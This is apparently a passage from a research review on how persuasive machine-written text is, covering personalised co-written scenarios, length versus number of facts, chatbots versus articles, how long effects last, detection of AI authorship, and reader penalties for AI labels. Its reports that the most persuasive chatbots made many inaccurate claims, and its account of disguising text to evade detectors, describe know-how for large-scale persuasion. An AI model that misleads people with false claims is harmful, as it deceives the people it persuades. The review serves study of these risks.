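A participant fills in a form about their circumstances. One instance of a language model uses the answers to write the beginning of a scene, such as a phone call about a medical appointment. A second predicts how the event would affect this person, and a third turns the prediction into a plot, which the participant doesn't see. The participant then continues the scene. Whenever they pause mid-sentence, a fourth instance suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

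On average, people received about 37 suggestions and accepted six. At the lengths the researchers set, six suggestions come to between 50 and 150 words from the model, besides the opening. The model mostly contributed settings and physical details, while the participants contributed thoughts and feelings. The researchers intended this division because people in early trials had objected when the system finished a sentence beginning "I was" with an emotion they didn't feel.

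The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. The main group spent about six minutes using the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second experiment, with 894 people, the main group wrote for seven minutes about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted card payments, navigation and phones. Each experiment also had two comparison groups: one read an expert-written story on the topic, and the other used the same system to write about an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity.

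The researchers asked how close the risk felt, using statements such as "Levels of scientific funding feel relevant to my life", and then asked about policy. The table gives the system's advantage over each comparison group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Against the expert-written story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding, policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
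| Satellite security, closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security, policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.54 means that the average participant who used the system supported satellite security more strongly than about 71% of those who read the expert's story. For science funding, where the advantage was 0.16, the figure is about 56%.

The expert-written story helps control for participants guessing what the researchers want, because its readers could also see that the study was about science funding or satellites. The unrelated writing task controls for effects of the writing system itself. Participants given that task also filled in the form, wrote about themselves and played with the suggestions, so the effort or fun of doing so cannot explain why the others cared more about satellites.

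Each comparison has a weakness that the other only partly makes up for. People who wrote about a celebrity were given no hint of the policy question, and people who read the expert's story did no writing. The results for satellite security are convincing mainly because the two comparisons agree. The evidence that attitudes changed on science funding is weak. The confidence interval for the comparison with the expert's story runs from 0.00 to 0.32, and that story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, not about long waits for a doctor.

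Comparing the two groups also can't show which part of the system caused the effect. It might have been the personal details, the act of writing or just a frightening scenario. Writing alone may account for much of the effect. *The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility* describes an earlier experiment in which people who wrote their own account of catching chlamydia felt more at risk than people who read a ready-made one. A useful third group would read a story that another participant had written with the system. A fourth group, who would read a finished story about themselves and write nothing, would be even more useful for testing whether long-form text persuades.

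### Did feeling closer change people's minds?

Ashkinaze and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether the system changed attitudes by making the risk feel closer. In the science experiment, the system raised perceived closeness by 0.80 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, and each standard deviation of closeness was associated with about 0.41 more support for funding. Multiplying these gives 0.33, the system's estimated effect on support through closeness.

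Only the first number comes from random assignment. The researchers did not assign anyone to feel close to science funding, so the second number may reflect differences that existed before the study. A woman whose sister works in a cancer laboratory will probably feel close to the issue and support more funding, whatever she wrote. The questions about closeness and attitudes also overlap. One item on closeness asked whether science funding felt relevant to the participant's life, and one item on attitudes asked whether American science had benefited them personally. People answered both sets after writing, so a change in attitude could also have made the issue feel closer.

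The results give a reason for doubt. The effect of 0.33 through closeness is three times the system's total effect of 0.10 on attitudes. For both to be right, the system must also have lowered support in some other way. Subtracting the columns in the table shows that readers of the expert's story felt about 0.44 standard deviations closer to science funding than people who wrote about something unrelated. At 0.41 per unit, their support should have been about 0.18 higher, but it was about 0.06 lower. In the satellite experiment, the same calculation predicts a rise of 0.32, but the observed difference was 0.13. The story might have put some readers off for other reasons, but feeling closer to an issue evidently doesn't guarantee more support.

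The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown causation. They calculated that, to explain away the result, a hidden influence on both closeness and attitudes would have to produce a correlation of about 0.40 between the unexplained parts of the two in the science experiment, and 0.56 or more in the satellite experiment. This rules out a weak influence, but it is less clear whether it rules out overlap between the questions, which people answered within minutes of each other.

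A similar analysis compared the system's stories with the expert's. The system's effect came mainly through closeness, either directly or by making the story more absorbing, and transportation added almost nothing on its own. The same doubts about causation apply, but if this finding is right, it matters more to a campaign that readers recognise their own lives in the story than that they become absorbed in it.

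A simpler explanation for the gap between the two topics is that people had firmer views on science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the other topic in the previous two years, and political ideology better predicted people's attitudes to it. Among people who knew little about science funding, the system raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but among the rest the difference was close to zero. In the experiments on articles and search summaries, people were also easier to persuade on obscure subjects.

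Participants' comments afterwards show that vivid details can work against a story. Many said the 14-month wait made the problem real to them, but many others said they didn't believe it. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Two complained of invented facts about their lives, including a call to an aunt who had died. Others became so involved in their own medical troubles that they stopped thinking about science funding as a policy. A resident of Eastbrook who wrote about her own family's water might likewise buy a filter and skip the council meeting.

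The researchers note that someone could use such a system to make an invented risk feel personal. Their participants knew the general scenario in advance and wrote part of the story themselves, but a campaign could choose not to warn its readers. The researchers asked only about closeness and policy attitudes, and only immediately after writing, so the results can't show whether participants believed that cuts to training grants would cause 14-month waits, or whether they still felt the same a week later.

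### Plays, podcasts and videos

There is even less evidence on scripts. Despite its title, the University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* tested a short story that took about three minutes to read. ChatGPT wrote one version of about 1,000 words, and the researchers made the other by adding metaphors, similes and imagery to the same storyline. They measured how engaged readers were, so the study provides some evidence about literary polish, but it included no performance and no story written independently of ChatGPT.

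In *AI vs. Human Voices* (2024), participants heard a human or an artificial voice correct myths about COVID-19 vaccines. They found the human voice more credible, and it influenced their attitudes more. Its advantage was greater when the message was told as a story. The study tested the effect of who reads a text aloud, not who wrote it. A campaign could avoid the disadvantage of an artificial voice by hiring an actor, and artificial voices have improved since then.

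Results from printed stories may not carry over to a performance. Someone listening to a radio play about Nora can't easily stop to check a claim, and a good actor can make a flat line more convincing. Music may arouse feelings that the words alone would not. To find out what a generated script contributes, researchers would have to record the same cast in several plays by a model and several by human writers, with a play about something else for the comparison group. They would then have to ask listeners about lead and the lease, as well as whether they enjoyed the play.

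## Does length matter, and how does a text compare with a conversation?

Results from texts of a few hundred words don't simply scale up to longer ones. Suppose the Eastbrook campaign replaces its 300-word article with a 1,200-word op-ed, and opposition to the lease rises by three more points. The op-ed makes twelve factual claims instead of three and takes five minutes to read instead of just over one. Residents spend longer thinking about their water, but more of them stop reading before the end. The campaign can't tell which of these differences produced the increase, or whether one of them made it smaller.

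### Separating words from facts

A researcher could separate the number of words from the number of facts with four texts.

| | Three claims | Twelve claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | The original article | A brisk list, with about 25 words per claim |
| 1,200 words | The same three claims, with about 400 words on each | The full op-ed |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of extra words when the number of claims stays the same, and comparing the columns shows the effect of extra claims at a fixed length. Software should draw the three claims at random from the twelve for each reader, so that the strongest ones don't all end up in one column. The researcher should also ask the final questions of people who stop reading halfway.

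Even this design doesn't isolate length completely. The 900 extra words about the same three claims could repeat the lead results, explain how old pipes corrode or describe a mother filling a kettle, and each might affect readers differently. The experiment would need several versions of the extra text.

No published experiment appears to have compared all four kinds of text using machine-written articles. Psychologists tested parts of the design on students in the 1980s, using messages written by people. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness*, describes two reasons why more arguments might be more persuasive. The extra arguments may give people more to think about, or people may follow a rule of thumb that more arguments make a better case. The first requires people to read the arguments, while the second could work on someone who only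 notices the article's length.

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closest to varying length alone. They presented 120 students with an interview in which a speaker gave three arguments against protecting the environment, totaling about 230 words in the short versions and 480 in the long ones. The long versions added detail but made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest had rated the two as similarly strong.

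A week or two earlier, participants had listed what they knew about the subject and what they had done about it. Among the 39 who listed least, the long versions moved opinion about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale. Among the 40 who listed most, the difference was only 0.1 points, and the quality of the arguments mattered instead. The researchers think that people who can't judge an argument take its length as a sign of strength. If so, length would help a campaign on an obscure topic, but the evidence is weak, because a direct test of whether length affected the groups differently was not significant.

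In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) varied the number of arguments, so her longer messages also had more content. Six arguments, for example in favour of sleeping less, persuaded students more than two did if the students expected to discuss the topic later. Students who expected to discuss something else responded about equally to both, and focused more on whether the speaker was likeable. But Wood and colleagues cite a study by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who judged a message superficially agreed with it more when it had nine arguments than when it had three. Perhaps six arguments are too few to look impressive at a glance.

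Adding weak arguments can also make a text less persuasive. In one experiment in *The paradox of argument strength*, people who read one strong argument for building a railway had an average attitude score of 3.75 towards the project, compared with 3.47 for people who also read three weak arguments. In another experiment in the same paper, however, weak arguments added to the effect of a strong one. If the Eastbrook campaign fills out its op-ed with complaints about the company's logo, it may lose some of the readers whom the lead results had convinced.

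### What made conversations persuasive

Researchers have far more data on the role of facts in conversations than in articles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it and then rated it again. The chats averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

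The models received one of eight instructions at random. When told to focus on facts and evidence, they moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out the person's views at length before arguing, both well-known techniques, were each less effective than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

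The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few instructions its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers call their measure "information density", although it counts claims per conversation, not per hundred words. A chat with 25 claims is probably longer than one with five, so this result doesn't separate the effect of facts from the effect of length either.

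Personalisation had little effect. The researchers tried telling the model what the person thought and why, training models on conversations that included details such as age and political party, and using such details to choose between draft replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point.

How developers trained a model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size but with different final training, differed by 3.50 points. For freely available models, the researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, which added 2.32 points. By comparison, they estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.59 points. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to increase the number of claims.

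They also tended to make the claims less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (a correlation of 0.84). But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive.

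| | Average condition | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one false claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive ones.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced slightly more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. An editor can check 25 claims in an article before printing it, whereas a chatbot's replies usually reach the reader unchecked. A campaign could therefore use articles to get the persuasive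 benefit of many facts without the errors.

### A chat against a 200-word message

In two of the three experiments, some participants read a single 200-word message written by a model instead of chatting with it. With GPT-4o, the conversation moved opinion 2.94 points further than the message, which made it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that each model's message alone moved opinion about 7 points, which is a lot for something people can read in under a minute.

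A message of this length is a poor proxy for a long article. The average chat took nine minutes, long enough to read about 2,100 words at 240 words a minute. An article of that length could include every fact from the chat and explain where each came from. The experiments show that nine minutes of chatting is more persuasive than one minute of reading, but that doesn't help a campaign choose between a chatbot and a full op-ed.

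Extra facts probably don't account for the whole gap. At 0.30 points per claim, a three-point advantage would take about ten more claims than the message contained, and the average conversation had only 5.6 in total, though some of the strongest models made many more. A chatbot can also answer a resident's own question, such as whether her street has lead pipes, and having to type a reply makes it harder for her to skim.

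### Holding a model to human length

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* came closer to testing length, because it limited how much a model could write. In its first study, models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

For the second study, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but the 1.0-point improvement in their persuasiveness was not significant. The researchers also ran a restricted version of the models, which matched the debaters' approximate reply length and speed.

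| Persuader | Words per reply | Wait for a reply | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 294 | Under 1 second | About 1,900 | About 37 | 13.8 points |
| Restricted model | 55 | 92 seconds | About 350 | About 12 | 9.7 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | About 280 | About 5 | 9.7 points |

(The words per conversation are the average reply multiplied by the average number of exchanges. The debaters' claims follow from the increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching.)

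The restricted model and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from −1.7 to 1.6 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a large difference. The restriction also lowered people's ratings of how strong the model's arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. Their ratings of how well the model understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much. The researchers conclude that the models' advantage probably came from supplying more information.

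Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers analyzed claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. This is the most direct evidence so far that facts matter more than length. But the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and people who are open to persuasion may ask more questions and so receive more facts.

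The tie between the restricted model and the coached debaters fits the explanation less well. The restricted model made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. Between the two versions of the model, tripling the number of claims went with a gain of about 4 points. At that rate, the restricted model should have beaten the debaters by about 3.5 points. Either the debaters chose or phrased their claims better, or people disliked something else about the restricted model.

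For long texts, the most useful comparison is between the two versions of the model. The unrestricted version wrote as many words as two op-eds. The restricted version wrote little more than a short article but still had about 70% of the unrestricted version's effect. If articles work the same way, a long article full of facts will persuade more people than a 300-word one, but far fewer than six times as many.

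There are good reasons to doubt that articles work the same way. The restriction reduced the words, facts and speed all at once, and some people may have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for each reply. The model could also choose its 37 claims in response to what the person had just typed, whereas an article makes the same 37 claims to everyone, including the resident who only cares about the water bill. People in the chat received the text in pieces of about 300 words and replied to each one, while a reader who sees 1,900 words at once may scroll to the end or leave.

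### When chatting made little difference

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position through a single generic message, a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn chat, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which encourages people to find their own reasons for changing.

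The researchers expected the generic message, the tailored message, the argumentative chat and the motivational interview to be increasingly persuasive, in that order. Instead, the first three had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. Where the methods worked, they moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers checked that the messages and chats made much the same arguments by having GPT-4o summarise each in one sentence and comparing the summaries. The interview was partly an exception because the model offered no information or arguments of its own, so its weakness fits the idea that facts account for much of the persuasion.

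These results conflict less with the 41% and 52% advantages than they seem to. If the generic message had an effect of 3 points, a chat that was 41% more persuasive would have added 1.2 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they may have missed a chat advantage of the same relative size, although in some comparisons the single message did slightly better.

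Their chats were also short, with people spending between a few seconds and a few minutes on the task, compared with an average of nine minutes in the British experiments. This gave the model less time to supply facts. The issues were divisive and every participant initially disagreed with the position being argued, which may have made it harder for any method to outperform the others. Both sets of experiments found that personalisation adds little or nothing to a good generic argument.

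In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people, mostly young adults, the same five facts about recycling or public transport as a machine-written essay, a chat with a model or a text-based adventure game. People in the chat and the game could not finish until the model had presented all five.

| | Essay | Chat | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the topic now mattered more to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
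| Believed more in the effectiveness of acting | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Intended to do more | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Facts remembered a day later, out of five | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

Only the first row shows a significant advantage for the chat. Each group had about 14 people, and 11 in the chat group said their views had changed, compared with four who read the essay. This is weak evidence of persuasion because the groups were small and people can misjudge whether they have been persuaded. Still, the result suggests that conversation may have an effect that extra facts can't explain.

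The game provides a rough test of length with the facts held constant. It used about 1,890 words to convey the same five facts that the chatbot conveyed in 534, and its players said they had learned less. Several also found the story unrealistic. The extra words of plot evidently didn't make the facts more convincing, although a better game might have.

### Matching an article to a chat

To test whether a chat persuades people through the conversation or the information in it, researchers could pair each person who chats with one who reads. After a resident of Eastbrook has discussed the lease with a model, the model would turn its side of the chat into an article with the same claims and word count. A second resident, chosen at random, would read the article, getting the same information but with no chance to influence what the model said. Of two other groups, one would read a 200-word message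 and the other would read something unrelated.

If the long article did as well as the chat, the advantage of conversation would come mostly from its content. If it did no better than the 200-word message, being able to reply would matter more. The difference could be small, and detecting a gap of 1.5 points would take about 2,260 people in each group, assuming answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.8 between the first and second answers. Researchers who have already recruited tens of thousands of people could easily recruit that many.

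### How long the effects lasted

One month after the first of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants who had chatted with GPT-4o for their opinions. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,782 people answered again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

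These figures are for conversations, and the effect of a static text might fade faster or more slowly. Chaiken telephoned her students about ten days after they had read the interviews. Her results supported the idea that changes of opinion last longer when people are persuaded by the arguments than when they are swayed by liking the speaker. If so, an op-ed that residents read closely could have a more lasting effect than a catchy short article, even if both had the same effect at first. Nobody seems to have tested this with machine-written texts of different lengths.

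More facts may also change behaviour less than they change opinions, as in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the kind of fact may matter. In the last study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a model gave people concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. People who talked to it gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who chatted about something non-political, while professional fundraisers raised giving by about 7 pence. The model used only this strategy, so the study can't show that those facts were the reason. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on giving.

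## Can anyone tell that a machine wrote the text, and does it matter?

An Eastbrook resident might dismiss the campaign's article entirely if she learns that a language model wrote it. But the article's origin makes it less persuasive only if someone first notices it, and if the discovery then changes her view of the lease as well as her view of the article.

### Most readers are guessing

In OpenAI's 2020 test, readers judging whether a person or GPT-3 had written a news article were right only 52% of the time. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether training would help. According to Dibia's summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's, and training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Dibia also cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a machine had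 written short self-descriptions, and were right 50% to 52% of the time.

Models write better now than GPT-3 did, but people have also seen far more machine-generated text, so their accuracy at detecting it could have risen or fallen. In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues showed people an unlabelled policy message by GPT-4o and asked who they thought had written it. Some 39% said a human, 31% said an AI and the rest were unsure. Nobody saw a human-written message for comparison, so this was not a proper detection test, but it suggests that most readers of a short persuasive text don't recognise when a machine wrote it.

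### Readers who know the style

Some people are much better than others at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each article, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same headline and about the same length. Readers judged the articles in batches of 60, half of them machine-written, and explained every decision.

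Five people judged the first batch of articles. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to random. Their confidence still averaged 4.03 out of 5. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who also did well. On the first batch, these five experts caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones, without any training or feedback.

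Both groups looked at vocabulary. The non-experts suspected any fancy word, while the experts knew which words models overuse, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament". The experts also noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. Some pointed out that journalists repeat "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". Non-experts thought good grammar was a sign of a human author, although people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. They also attributed anything in a neutral tone to a machine, although news reporters write that way too.

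In two of the five batches, the machine-written articles had been altered to hide their origin. The experts' majority vote was still right about every article in both. Individual experts were less reliable. In the harder batch, one expert caught none of the 30 disguised articles, and another flagged seven of the 30 human-written articles as machine-written. Some software did worse than the majority vote. The commercial detector GPTZero caught every undisguised GPT-4o article but only 47% of the disguised articles in the harder batch.

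Voting explains much of the experts' success. Across all five batches, the average expert caught about 87% of the machine-written articles. If five readers each have an 87% chance of catching an article and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them will catch it 98% of the time. The experts' majority vote caught 99.3%. A newspaper could hire such a panel for about $10 an article at the rates Russell and colleagues paid, but an individual reader has only her own judgment.

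Nine readers are also too few to show how many frequent users of language models have this skill, and the skill may go out of date. When the researchers switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one expert who relied heavily on vocabulary caught 80% of the machine-written articles, down from 97%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones.

### Asking a model who wrote it

A detector's true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags by mistake. Neither rate alone is enough to judge a detector's accuracy. For example, a program that flags every text has a true positive rate of 100% but is useless.

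Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether general-purpose language models can detect machine-written text when given only a simple instruction. They used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews, with an average length of about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram, a leading commercial detector. Among 9,687 texts known to be written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one (0.01%) and Pangram none. Carbon's true error rate on such texts could plausibly be as high as 0.06%. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker and another for Google DeepMind.

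Language models have only recently become good at identifying who wrote a text. On a smaller sample that included mixed human and machine work, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time in 2024, while the best current models score about 94%. The current models may have seen some of the public collections in training, but their accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that postdate their training data.

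The results for news were less clear. On 1,000 recent articles, several leading models flagged as machine-written between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human-written. Some of these flags may be correct, since nobody can verify who wrote the articles and newer models may have written a few of them.

Suppose a news site receives 10,000 articles, of which 5%, or 500, are machine-written. The table shows what would happen at different error rates.

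| Who checks | True positive rate | False positive rate | Machine-written articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at its benchmark rates | 97% | 0.01% | 485 | 1 | 99.8% |
| The same, with more false positives | 97% | 0.5% | 485 | 48 | 91% |
| The same, with many more | 97% | 5% | 485 | 475 | 51% |
| One expert reader | 92.7% | 4.0% | 464 | 380 | 55% |
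| One non-expert reader | 56.7% | 51.7% | 284 | 4,912 | 5% |

A false positive rate of 5% makes nearly half of the flags wrong, because human-written articles outnumber machine-written ones by 19 to one. The share of wrong flags grows as machine-written articles become rarer. If only 50 of the 10,000 articles were machine-written, even a false positive rate of 0.5% would make about half of the flags wrong. The non-expert's flags are hardly better than picking articles at random.

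The 97% applies only to texts that a machine wrote from start to finish. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the leading models detected the machine's prose in 77% to 81% of cases. Part of this drop comes from how Desai and colleagues define machine prose. They include any human text that has passed through a model, and in the lightest edits of one collection the model changed a median of only 2% of the words. Still, the Eastbrook article belongs in this mixed category if the campaigner chose the three claims and had a model write them up.

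Machine involvement is even harder to detect in the reverse case, where a model plans the argument and a person puts it into her own words. Detectors correctly classify the prose as human. When asked where the ideas came from, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the machine in 98% of such texts, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. A machine can therefore supply an argument without leaving much trace in the wording.

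Models can sometimes also identify the company whose model wrote a text, which could help investigators trace a propaganda campaign. Fable 5.2 identified the right company for nearly all stories, news articles and op-eds by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those by models from eight other developers. It almost never identified the exact model if that model came out in 2026.

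### A prize, an accusation and a folder of drafts

In May 2026 the magazine *Granta* published "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, ran the story through the AI detector Pangram and got a result of 100%, according to Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026). *Granta*'s publisher, Rausing (2026), showed the story to Claude. Claude's response was that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though a few passages didn't fit the pattern. Rausing added that this verdict might be biased.

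The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had not used detection software. Its director-general, Razmi Farook, said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that the entries were unpublished, so uploading them raised questions of consent and ownership, and that the tools could be wrong. The foundation instead interviewed the regional winners and examined their notes, working drafts and time-stamped documents. On 22 June it announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that it was satisfied no AI had written the winning stories. Nazir won the overall prize eight days later, Scroll.in reported in *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

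The accusation had consequences anyway. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). The foundation also postponed the opening of the 2027 competition to review its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026).

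In a similar case in the autumn, *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter", the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing, as machine-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem. A digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of four successive drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of work, and the Caine Prize confirmed the award in November. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) describes a social media debate over whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors.

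If the organisers of both prizes are right, a detector that made no mistakes on 9,687 human texts was wrong about two prizewinners within a few months. This could happen partly because critics looked for prizewinners that might be machine-written rather than choosing stories at random, and the hundreds of stories that pass go unreported. An average error rate can also hide a high rate for one kind of writing. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, argues that detectors are biased against people who write "non-standard" English. If 100 of the 9,687 human texts were literary stories in Caribbean or African English, a detector that wrongly flagged one of them and no other text would have an error rate of 1% for those stories but only about 0.01% overall.

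Desai and colleagues write that *Granta* was "just a few months early" in asking a model, because the latest models are as good as specialised detectors. That may be true for sorting thousands of texts, but when a single story is in question, its writer can show drafts, which are better evidence than any score based on the wording. Readers of an anonymous propaganda site have no identifiable writer to ask for drafts.

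### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

Outside experiments, nobody tells readers to look for signs that a machine wrote the text. Dibia examined what readers write unprompted in 863 critical Amazon reviews (one to three stars) of 78 bestselling non-fiction books, which are far longer than the texts in the experiments. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that the book was AI-generated, and a second model's scores agreed closely with the first's.

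Only 4.4% of the reviews raised the suspicion that a machine wrote the text. The share was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews). Gardening books had the next highest share, 5.7%, partly because readers had noticed authors who didn't seem to exist and pictures that looked artificial.

Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or generic writing. Others had evidence, such as the several readers of one book who independently complained of pasted chatbot answers. Complaints about thin content and poor presentation were also more common in reviews that raised suspicions of AI than in other critical reviews. It is hard to say whether the suspicion or the dissatisfaction came first, since bored readers may start to suspect a machine, and readers who believe a machine wrote the book may judge it more harshly.

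Dibia did not establish who had written the books, so the figures show how often reviewers suspected AI, not how often they were right. They also leave out satisfied readers, who may have suspected a machine and not minded. The most frequently accused book averaged 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI, so a shopper who looked only at the rating would not learn of the suspicion.

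### Readers like a labelled text less

To test how beliefs about authorship affect readers, researchers give everyone the same text and change only who they say wrote it. *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) used this method with human-written fiction before ChatGPT existed. In the first experiment, 325 people recruited in Germany read a story of 310 or 379 words about a couple. Those who believed an AI had written it were less absorbed, with an average transportation score of 4.35 out of 7 compared with 4.91, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

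In the second experiment, 489 Americans read story openings of 336 to 431 words. The label again reduced transportation, by 0.45 standard deviations, when the story was about everyday life, such as a family dinner. For science fiction, the reduction was 0.17 and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that readers find a machine a more plausible author for a story about robots.

The researchers excluded 71 people from the first experiment because they misremembered the stated author. This may have made the two groups less comparable and probably made the label's effect look larger than it would be among inattentive readers. The researchers also introduced the AI author at greater length than the human one. But they found the same effect for everyday stories in the second experiment, where they reminded forgetful participants who the stated author was.

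In a much larger project, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tried many ways to remove the penalty, but none worked reliably. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that 27,491 people took part in 16 experiments, most of which used stories and poems by ChatGPT. The researchers varied the narrator, tone and genre, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They also had some people read about AI's impressive abilities beforehand, and gave the program a name and a gender. Readers rated text described as a collaboration, in which a person had used AI as a tool, as low as text attributed to the machine alone.

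Their robots did not consistently reduce the penalty, so the exception for science fiction may be less general than Messingschlager and Appel's result suggests. The data best fitted the explanation that readers considered machine-written work less authentic.

The penalty was persistent but small. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to the Ross School of Business's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7. The data come from March 2023 to June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since then as people got used to machine-written text.

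These experiments measured absorption, quality, creativity and enjoyment, but not whether the story changed anyone's mind. A reader who learns that Nora doesn't exist can think less of her story and still worry about old pipes. If each standard deviation of transportation lost reduced a story's effect on belief by 0.3 standard deviations, the 0.45 loss in transportation would reduce that effect by about 0.14 standard deviations. Chu and Liu's label did weaken the beliefs their stories supported, which is some direct evidence of such a loss.

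### Are they less persuaded?

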